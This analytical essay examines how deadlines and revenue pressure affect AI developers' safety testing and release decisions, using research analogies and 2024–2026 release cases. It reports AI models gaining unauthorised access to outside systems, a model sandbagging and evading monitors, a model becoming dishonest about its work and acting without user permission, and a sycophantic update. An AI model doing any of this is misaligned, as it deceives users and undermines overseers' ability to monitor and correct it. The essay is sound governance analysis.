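A developer whose model disappoints can cancel it or spend more on it. Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) reports the founding experiment on what he called *escalation of commitment*, people's tendency to put more into a failing choice because they made it themselves. He asked 240 business students to imagine running a company's finances. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, while others heard that a predecessor had chosen. All then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions.

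Students gave a division that had done badly about $13.1 million of the new money if they had chosen it themselves, and about $9.4 million if someone else had chosen it.

The finding became a standard explanation for runaway projects, but it hasn't replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish version of the same case to a larger sample and analysed 365 answers. Responsibility for the first choice made no difference, and people gave more to the division that was doing better. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this failure and one mixed result in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

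Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to write a short defence of it. Białek and colleagues left this step out of the Polish study because they thought it would make the comparison less clear. If people escalate to justify themselves, writing the defence may be what makes them commit further. Executives at AI developers constantly have to defend their choices to boards, lenders and the press, so Staw's version may be closer to their situation than the replication is.

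A field study of banks gives the idea some support outside the laboratory. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that they were more likely to write off bad loans after senior managers had left. One would expect this if managers protect loans they made themselves. But new managers also have a selfish reason to write off old loans quickly, because the losses then count against their predecessors.

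Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, studied how people treat new information after a bad choice. In their experiments, people responsible for that choice looked for evidence on both sides about as evenly as other participants did, but they gave more weight to the evidence that favoured continuing. This partly explained why they invested more.

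If managers at AI developers do the same, a manager who approved a costly training run might sincerely ask for more safety tests and then interpret the ambiguous results too favourably. Having somebody else interpret the results would help more than ordering additional tests. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) found conditional support for giving the later decision to a different person. The evidence is weaker for another proposed remedy, holding managers accountable for how they decided instead of for the outcome. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a two-experiment replication that failed even though the researchers had strengthened the method for the second experiment.

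Escalation matters less for AI than for a dam or a railway, because a developer whose model disappoints can use the same chips for the next one. Escalation is a bigger risk when a finished model works well but has an unresolved safety problem. The developer has already spent the money and would earn a great deal from the model, and the only obstacle to releasing it is a judgement about how serious the problem is.

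### Meeting earnings forecasts

Listed companies must report their profits every three months, and analysts compare the results with a forecast. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives about what they would do to avoid missing the forecast. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance. More than half would delay a new project, even if that cost the company a little value. Far fewer said they would change the assumptions in their accounts.

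The executives may have preferred to cut real spending because auditors don't object to such cuts. A company that postpones maintenance breaks no rule, and its accounts look better for a while. Safety testing at an AI developer is similar, since shareholders can't tell from a quarterly report whether a test took four weeks or eight.

These answers were about hypothetical situations, so they could exaggerate or understate what executives do. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel matched US government records of actual injuries and illnesses at individual workplaces with the parent companies' profits. Injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher in years when a company met or barely beat the analysts' forecast than in years when it missed or comfortably beat it.

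A busy year doesn't seem to explain this. More work brings both higher profits and more accidents, so companies that beat the forecast comfortably should then have had the most injuries, and they didn't. Caskey and Ozel also found signs of heavier workloads and unusual spending cuts at the companies that barely met it. The pattern was weaker where unions were stronger and where injury claims raised a company's insurance premiums more, which suggests that managers economised on safety mainly where they faced little resistance or financial penalty.

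This is the best of the company studies for judging whether financial targets can cause physical harm. The forecast came from outside the company, managers checked their own performance against it, and the harm was visible within the year. But the study can't prove that the forecast caused the injuries, because forecasts weren't randomly assigned to companies.

Katherine Gunny (2010) found a more favourable result for managers. In *The Relation Between Earnings Management Using Real Activities Manipulation and Future Performance*, companies that seemed to have cut spending to just meet a profit benchmark did better in later years than companies that hadn't made such cuts and had missed or just met the benchmark. Perhaps the cuts were sensible, or the managers knew that good years were coming. However, she measured later profit, which would hardly reflect injuries to workers.

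Anthropic, now a listed company, will face the same quarterly comparison. So will OpenAI if it lists its shares as planned, and it already has internal revenue targets to meet. Neither is likely to be much like a factory, where cutting corners mostly injures employees, and unions, insurers and government inspectors count the cases. A developer that releases a model too early is more likely to harm strangers, and it may be hard to trace the harm back to a shortened test. Caskey and Ozel's results suggest that this makes cutting corners more tempting.

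### Deadlines at the US drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. In 1992, Congress let it charge those companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It had to decide on most standard applications within a year, a limit later cut to ten months, and on the most important applications within six months. The agency began making more of its decisions in the last weeks before the deadlines.

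*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the FDA's most serious warning. The estimates were very imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and the first could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

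FDA staff objected that Carpenter and his co-authors had some of their data wrong, and that the agency couldn't reproduce the result from its own records. The researchers published a correction and stood by their general conclusion. The FDA's complaint was serious because there were so few withdrawals that moving two or three drugs from one group to the other could change the result considerably.

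Later studies have mostly supported the association. Carpenter and three other colleagues found it again in 2012 with a larger dataset, and suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017), a separate team, followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Nearly a third had a significant safety problem after approval. Problems were 1.9 times as frequent (plausible range 1.2 to 3.1) among products approved close to a deadline. This estimate is smaller and more believable than the 2008 one.

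The association doesn't prove that haste caused the problems, because difficult drugs take longer to review. Suppose reviewers approve 60 straightforward drugs early and 40 difficult ones just before the deadline. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second later cause problems, drugs approved near the deadline will be three times as risky even though nobody rushed. Downing and colleagues also found that the quickest reviews, those under 200 days, were followed by about half as many problems. That fits this explanation, since easy cases finish early, and it also shows that a fast review can be a good one.

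US patent examiners get a set number of hours for each application, and the allowance shrinks when they are promoted. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through their promotions. With less time, the same people searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Promotion could change an examiner in other ways too, but differences in how hard the cases were probably don't explain the result. The study suggests that checkers who are short of time tend to err towards approval, perhaps because a rejection takes more work to justify.

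Other research found little or no harm from the FDA's deadlines overall. Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2005) found no significant difference between the shares of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons before and after the 1992 law. The US government's audit office had put those shares at 3.1% before and 3.5% after. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They calculated that the loss was about 56,000 years even if the law caused every death from the drugs later withdrawn. But Cassie Frank and colleagues (2014) counted serious new warnings as well as withdrawals, and found that about 27 in 100 drugs had one or the other after the law, up from 21 before it.

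These results are consistent with the finding about drugs approved just before deadlines. The 1992 law that set the deadlines also gave the FDA money for hundreds of reviewers, so comparing the years before and after it measures the combined effect of both. The extra staff could have made most reviews better while the deadlines made a few worse. An AI developer that wants to test models faster could learn from this that a short schedule is much less dangerous if the testing team also gets more staff and computing power.

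Deadlines affected some approvals at the FDA, and they are likely to affect an AI developer's release decisions more. The FDA's reviewers didn't work for the companies whose drugs they judged, and the agency earned nothing from sales. More importantly, its deadline was for a decision, so a reviewer with doubts could reject the application, or send it back with questions, and still be on time. A developer that has promised customers a model in June can keep its promise only by releasing one.

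Holding back an AI model that is useful for finding drugs or fixing software flaws does some harm, as delaying a medicine does. Philipson's figures show that the harm from delay can exceed the harm from early release. But a regulator can stop a dangerous drug from injuring more people by withdrawing it, while a developer can't withdraw a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them.

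### The space shuttle Columbia

The shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and knocked a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found this physical cause and then examined how NASA made decisions.

One of the pressures it identified was a launch deadline. NASA's part of the International Space Station had run far over budget, and the White House and Congress had more or less put the agency on probation. To win back their trust, NASA promised that by 19 February 2004 it would launch the section that completed the station's American core. This required ten shuttle flights in under 16 months. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date.

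In October 2002, foam from a space shuttle's fuel tank struck one of its booster rockets. NASA could have classified the strike as an in-flight anomaly, which would have obliged it to deal with the problem before flying again. Instead, managers asked for a study of the foam and let the due date slip. Two more shuttles, the second of them Columbia, took off before the study was finished. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get photographs of its wing, but managers didn't pursue the requests. One manager worried about how the foam might affect the schedule of later flights.

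NASA's classification works like some of the thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks. Calling the foam an anomaly would have triggered a rule that delayed the next launch, so the people who wanted to launch had a reason to call it something else. The rule applied only if managers used that word, so they could avoid the delay without breaking the rule. Anthropic was in a comparable position when it had to say whether AI had doubled the speed of its research.

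The Board didn't conclude that the date alone caused the accident. Columbia was on a science mission that didn't visit the station, and NASA had already postponed it repeatedly, so managers were willing to delay at least some launches. Foam had also been coming off shuttle tanks since the first flight in 1981, long before anyone promised February 2004. Investigators who know that a shuttle broke up will look for warnings managers ignored, and there is no similar inquiry into the dates NASA met safely.

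In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan had given a different explanation for the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Over many flights, engineers had seen small amounts of damage to the seals in the booster rockets. Each time the shuttle came back safely, they accepted a little more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, and argued that managers hadn't knowingly traded safety for schedule. The Board thought much the same had happened with the foam.

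Her explanation, unlike one based on deadlines, could apply to an AI developer that has no deadline. Suppose a model shows a slightly worrying behaviour in testing, the developer releases it, and nothing bad follows. The staff have some reason to worry less when the next model shows the same behaviour, and they may be right. But a run of lucky releases would look the same. The developer's standards could weaken this way, and a deadline would mainly speed that up by leaving less time to ask why the behaviour occurs.

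NASA's safety staff also depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, and the Board found that this left them too weak to challenge the programme. The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would have to approve any exception to the safety requirements, with a budget that the programme didn't control. It accepted that deadlines are useful to managers, but wanted NASA to review them regularly and make sure it understood any added risk. At an AI developer, the safety team's salaries and computing come from the company that needs the revenue from the next model.

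## Release decisions at AI developers, case by case

### GPT-4o and the one-week test

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the safety framework it had published five months earlier. According to the Sun Journal, the framework called for human evaluators, including experienced biologists, and for outside auditors if the risks looked high enough.

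OpenAI completed safety testing for GPT-4 Omni in one week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* says three people told the Washington Post that the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling far more capable AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

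OpenAI replied that GPT-4o's launch had been stressful for the safety team but that the company hadn't cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. A member of the team responsible for the tests conceded that the approach was "just not the best way to do it", according to Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*.

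Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and they were probably right. When OpenAI published its results that August, it rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which its framework allowed release. The procedure was new, so inexperience may explain some of the trouble. A week of testing can be enough if testers have already examined a nearly finished version.

The party invitations are harder to explain away, because they suggest that managers had settled on the date without waiting for the results. The case is good evidence that a launch date shortened a safety test, but not that a longer test would have stopped the release.

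### Shorter tests and late reports in 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time again, leaving staff and outside groups only days to examine some models. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, according to Windows Central. One source said of the technology that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

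Automation is a reasonable explanation for some of the difference. OpenAI had few established tests when it finished GPT-4, and it spent part of the six months training the model to refuse harmful requests. But one GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Automated tests can quickly check for known problems but are much less likely to find one that nobody has thought of.

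Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began flattering users and agreeing with almost anything they told it. The company withdrew the update within days. It admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because its measurements and early users' reactions were good. Nobody has reported a deadline in this case. OpenAI seems to have trusted the wrong evidence, a mistake it could have made however much time it had.

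Developers also published safety reports after releasing the models they described. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists two examples from OpenAI: its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 in April. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't one of its most advanced models and so didn't need a separate report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a first, rather thin safety document for it about three weeks later. Google called the release experimental and said it had already tested the model. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge.

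A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, since a company may finish testing before the release and need more time to write up the results. But if outsiders learn about a gap in the testing three weeks after the release, they can't object to it beforehand. A company under pressure can also postpone a report with almost no consequences, much as the executives in the earnings survey preferred cuts that no auditor would question.

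In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, because it wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records Sam Altman's reason, that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, less than four weeks later. Because the model was free to download, the delay cost OpenAI little revenue.

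### The "code red" of December 2025

Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo at OpenAI at the start of December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3. Goldman (2025) describes the memo as an alarm over Google's comeback. OpenAI already had a new model, GPT-5.2, and The Verge's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* reported that the company had brought its planned launch forward to 9 December because of competitive pressure. OpenAI released the model on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve it.

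Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but wasn't the reason it came out that week. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, quotes her as saying that the company had worked on the model "for many months". Business customers had been trying it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a usable version before Altman's memo.

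Both accounts could be true, because a company can spend months building a model and still launch it a couple of weeks early. The customers' trials don't show how long the safety tests took, because customers were checking how well the model did their work. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols. No employee has publicly disputed this for GPT-5.2, and the reported request for more time was about quality.

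There is fairly good evidence of schedule pressure, but very little that it weakened a release requirement. The pressure also came from a rival's launch. OpenAI made room for the work by postponing other projects, including advertising, which a company can do without changing its tests.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model it could have sold, because it judged the model too good at hacking for general release. It gave access only to selected organisations that would use the model to secure their software. Nobody has reported that Anthropic had promised customers a release date.

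Anthropic's description of the danger was at least partly right. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Amodei said in June that Mythos had found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser and thousands inside private companies. He also said withholding the model had hurt Anthropic commercially, according to CEOInterviews.

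Anthropic's revenue grew steeply that spring, so any damage was to sales it might otherwise have made. Anthropic was also short of computing power and might have struggled to offer a popular new model to everybody even if Mythos had been harmless.

The computing shortage made it easier for Anthropic to hold Mythos back, but it doesn't explain why the company gave access to organisations that could repair software. If Anthropic had only wanted to ration computing, it could have raised the price and sold to whoever paid most. The restriction was probably a safety decision.

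On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). During the wait of about two months, Anthropic had developed a way to sell most of the model's abilities without the most dangerous ones and had arranged to rent more computing power from SpaceX. Either development could have determined the release date.

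### GPT-5.6 and the White House

Two weeks later, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had made such a request of an American AI company before a release. OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners while officials worked out how to test new models for security risks.

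SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Altman told staff complying was the fastest path to a broad release. So OpenAI had a commercial reason to accept the limit, even though Altman said it wasn't the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The public launch followed on 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the administration made a similar request to Anthropic. If OpenAI alone waits two weeks, some customers may move to Anthropic, but if both companies wait, neither gains much from the other's delay. A company that delays a release under its own rules doesn't have this protection, because its competitors don't have to wait.

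### OpenAI's training pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, while it strengthened the security of its research systems and extended its monitoring.

Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI had paused "much of its model development". OpenAI describes a narrower pause. It says that some research resumed sooner under tighter controls, and that most of the computing used for its upcoming Astra model between 20 July and 6 August was for testing the new protections.

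OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer, until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no sum. It estimates that the new monitoring, which continues after the pause, uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI could therefore do about a sixth less monitored work, and a job that used to take ten weeks would take twelve.

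OpenAI hadn't announced a launch date for Astra, though it had promised an automated research intern by September. It had strong reasons to pause that were unrelated to its safety framework. The incident had harmed another company, and several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said more researchers would leave without a pause. Refusing to pause could therefore have slowed OpenAI down too.

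Anthropic made the opposite choice that August. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to systems during testing, but it argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic was about three months from listing its shares, while Altman had told staff in June that he was leaning towards delaying OpenAI's listing until 2027. If a coming listing creates schedule pressure, the company closer to listing should be less willing to pause. But the incidents differed, and Anthropic may have had better safeguards, so comparing these two companies provides only weak evidence of such pressure.

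### Where the computing went

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company was pausing any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, although it hadn't yet confirmed the rating.

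OpenAI later published how its allocation of reinforcement-learning computing changed over the next week. The amount allocated to the Astra class of models fell by a further 59.2%, while the amount for other classes rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply how much computing each group had. If the Astra allocation before 7 August was 100 units, it fell by 59.2 units, and the other models gained about 85% of that, or about 50 units. That gain was a 17.2% rise, so the other models must have started with about 293 units.

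| | Before the restriction | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

A restriction that cut Astra's computing by more than half reduced total computing by only about 2%, evidently because researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting.

Pausing one model costs a developer less than it might seem from its bills. Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer owes the same rent whether or not it uses the chips. The rent is therefore a poor reason to resume a dangerous training run, and an even weaker one when the chips can be used for other work. Managers who understand this should find it easier to respect a release gate.

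Pausing one model may hardly slow a developer's research as a whole. OpenAI concludes that computing under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". Researchers can also experiment on an older model and later apply what they learn to the restricted one. To slow AI progress in general, a pause would have to limit chip use across all models, or at least across all large training runs.

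OpenAI's reinforcement-learning computing fell sharply in July, when the restrictions covered much more of its work. A broad pause can leave paid-for chips idle, but the waste is modest for a company of this size. Anthropic, for example, spent about $108 million a day on compute in the third quarter. A two-week pause that left a fifth of that capacity idle would waste about $300 million, less than 2% of the company's revenue for the quarter. A developer would usually lose more from selling its next model late.

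The August figures cover one week and only some kinds of research. OpenAI doesn't divide the other experiments into safety work and attempts to build more capable models. Over several months, researchers might run out of useful things to do with the older models, or they might build a replacement for Astra that the restriction didn't cover.

### The release of Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later released it as GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. The release came 27 days after OpenAI announced that the model might meet the threshold. OpenAI opened access to paying customers over the following days, and WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026) reported on 8 September that the model was reaching ChatGPT.

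The general version of OpenAI's Astra refused advanced hacking tasks, and a small group of testers got the model's full abilities first. OpenAI had also trained Astra to resist *jailbreaks*, attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI added automated checks on users' activity. Other monitors watched the model's reasoning and actions, and could stop it if it seemed to exceed its authority.

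In a test based on the July incident, Astra never went beyond what testers had authorised, even when the task was extremely hard. OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorisation in 56% of attempts, but the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave 48%. The difference hardly affects the comparison, though it suggests that the company was still revising its results in the last days before launch.

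OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes also evade them during sabotage tasks. Its clean results on other tests are less reassuring because it can hide what it is doing. OpenAI replied that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

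Astra reportedly used a *looped transformer*, a design that runs information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Some outside researchers worried more about the precedent, telling Fortune (2026) that other developers might copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read their models' reasoning at all.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to hurry the release of GPT-6 Astra, since it was trying to regain the initiative from Anthropic, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Even the few days between the first release and the wider one frustrated customers enough that Altman apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the limited launch also gave the company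 time to add computing for "a very large model", so safety wasn't the only reason for the staged release.

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for weeks, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows release once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is a matter of judgement, and it lets the company's leaders overrule their safety advisers. No one outside the company has reported that they did so here. The simplest explanation for the release date is that the safeguards were ready, but the public record would look much the same if OpenAI had decided in August to launch in early September.

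### The model that OpenAI cancelled

The clearest conflict between a release date and a safety test came later that month. OpenAI had planned an October launch for GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had abandoned the launch (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

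Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, said the model had become less consistently honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press ahead without asking users for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. OpenAI decided to put the work into making later models safer.

In this case, the release date was near when tests produced bad results, and OpenAI abandoned the date. The company was also about to fall well short of its revenue target. The model's absence may have been one reason, though competition could also explain the shortfall.

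There was also a commercial argument for cancelling. Businesses don't want a model that lies about whether it has finished a job, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra. The company was also under scrutiny. According to a BBC story quoted in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026), it had just disclosed incidents from June involving its models. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who had asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra, welcomed the cancellation but complained that the public still had to trust companies to do the right thing.

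OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest with users. There may be good technical reasons for deciding the two cases differently, since GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on most other safety tests. But customers notice when a model deceives them, and hardly any would notice that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Commercial pressure could therefore help enforce release standards for honesty while weakening those for monitorability.

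### How much the cases can prove

Employees who think a company rushed its tests have a reason to call a reporter, but nobody leaks the news that testing went well. Companies also announce the delays that make them look careful. Suppose a developer makes 30 release decisions. It rushes the tests in six and delays two launches for safety. If employees leak half of the rushed cases and the company announces both delays, outsiders hear about three rushed launches and two delays. They might conclude that the developer rushes most of its launches, when it rushes one in five.

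These biases don't fully explain the differences between the cases. With GPT-4o, the complaint was that staff had too little time to look for problems, and they expected to find none. With Mythos and both Astra models, the developer already had evidence of a problem and accepted a delay or cancellation. Deadlines may rarely lead managers to ignore a danger that testers have found, but they can leave testers too little time to find one. That would fit the drug-approval research, which suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion.

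This explanation is tentative, because the models also changed. GPT-4o wasn't dangerous enough to seriously test a release gate, whereas by 2026 both the government and the press were watching for hacking ability. Even managers who would have delayed GPT-4o if it had been as capable as Astra would have handled its release the same way in 2024.

The cases also don't show what a developer would have done without its target. OpenAI might have tested GPT-4o for a week even if it hadn't planned a party, and Anthropic might have restricted Mythos for longer if it hadn't needed the sales. The people who described the hurried launches mostly blamed competition and customer demand. Nobody has publicly traced any of the launch dates to a compute contract, a lender or a capability forecast.

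The delays were also short.

| Model | Reason for holding it back | Time until release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | More safety tests | Less than four weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking ability | About two months, until a model of the same class |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Government request | About two weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Possible Critical hacking ability | Just under four weeks |
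| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and acting without permission | Cancelled |

In every case, the developer had other models to sell while it waited. A developer would face a harder test if it found a serious fault in a model it needed to sell to pay its suppliers. OpenAI is closer to that position than Anthropic is, and since December its president has been telling staff to weigh projects by how soon they bring in revenue.

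## Safety policies that are meant to withstand deadlines

An AI developer writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it whenever its leaders agree. A release gate therefore helps near a launch date only if managers would find it hard to reinterpret the rule, shorten the tests or change the text.

### What the three frameworks require

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026. OpenAI published the current version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

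| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a gate | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, carry out sabotage, or greatly speed up research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The company's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
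| Minimum testing time | None | None | None |
| Effect of rivals | Some duties to delay depend on what rivals are doing | OpenAI may lower its requirements after a rival's release, on conditions | Google expects the full benefit of its security measures only if the whole industry adopts them |

GPT-4o's one-week test would have been long enough under any of these policies, provided that managers judged the results sufficient.

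The people who decide whether to release a model all work for the company or sit on its board. OpenAI's leaders can overrule their safety advisers, though in 2024 the company gave a committee of its board the authority to delay a launch. Google's governance body must approve a *safety case*, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable, before the company deploys a model broadly, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The word "broadly" leaves Google some room to decide which releases need approval. For example, it called its March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the governance section is thin and provides little accountability to anyone outside the company.

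Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). This should reduce conflicts with deadlines, because its engineers should have less to build in the last weeks before a launch.

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer reviews major contracts to check that they fit the safety policy. In principle, the officer could object to a deal with an unsafe deadline before anyone signs it. But the only example Anthropic gives is deployment partnerships, and it doesn't mention computing leases. The officer, Sam McCandlish, is also a co-founder, so he presumably has a large financial stake in the company.

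Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. A year later, the company began asking its staff for an argument that a model was safely below each capability threshold, because a fixed list of tests could miss new dangers. That reason is good, but a manager in a hurry can more easily accept a slightly weak argument than ignore a failed test.

Anthropic has also changed a requirement shortly before having to meet it. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic said that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk, since attackers were more likely to get round its safeguards in other ways. The explanation may be right, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had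 given it six months earlier.

The current policy still allows this, because Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between late February and early July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened outside checks, so frequent revision isn't bad in itself.

California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This penalty is modest, since Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit this law and European rules. The California law makes it riskier for a company to break its own rules secretly, but the company can still change them openly.

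### When a rival releases first

The April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

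Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revision divided safety experts and that the company had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. The old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so dropping it changed less than it might seem.

The argument for the rival clause is that withholding a capability protects nobody if everyone can already get it elsewhere. If a free model gives detailed help with a certain kind of hacking, OpenAI's refusal to do the same mainly inconveniences people who want to defend their systems.

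The argument against it is that several developers could use the same reasoning at once. Suppose five companies each add a 1% chance of a disaster. Each can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference, but together they create a risk of almost 5%. The promise to stay ahead of the rival also offers limited protection. If OpenAI's safeguards score 80 on some scale and a careless rival's score 40, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to 45 and still keep that promise. OpenAI would then have to rely on its estimate of overall risk, the hardest condition for an outsider to check.

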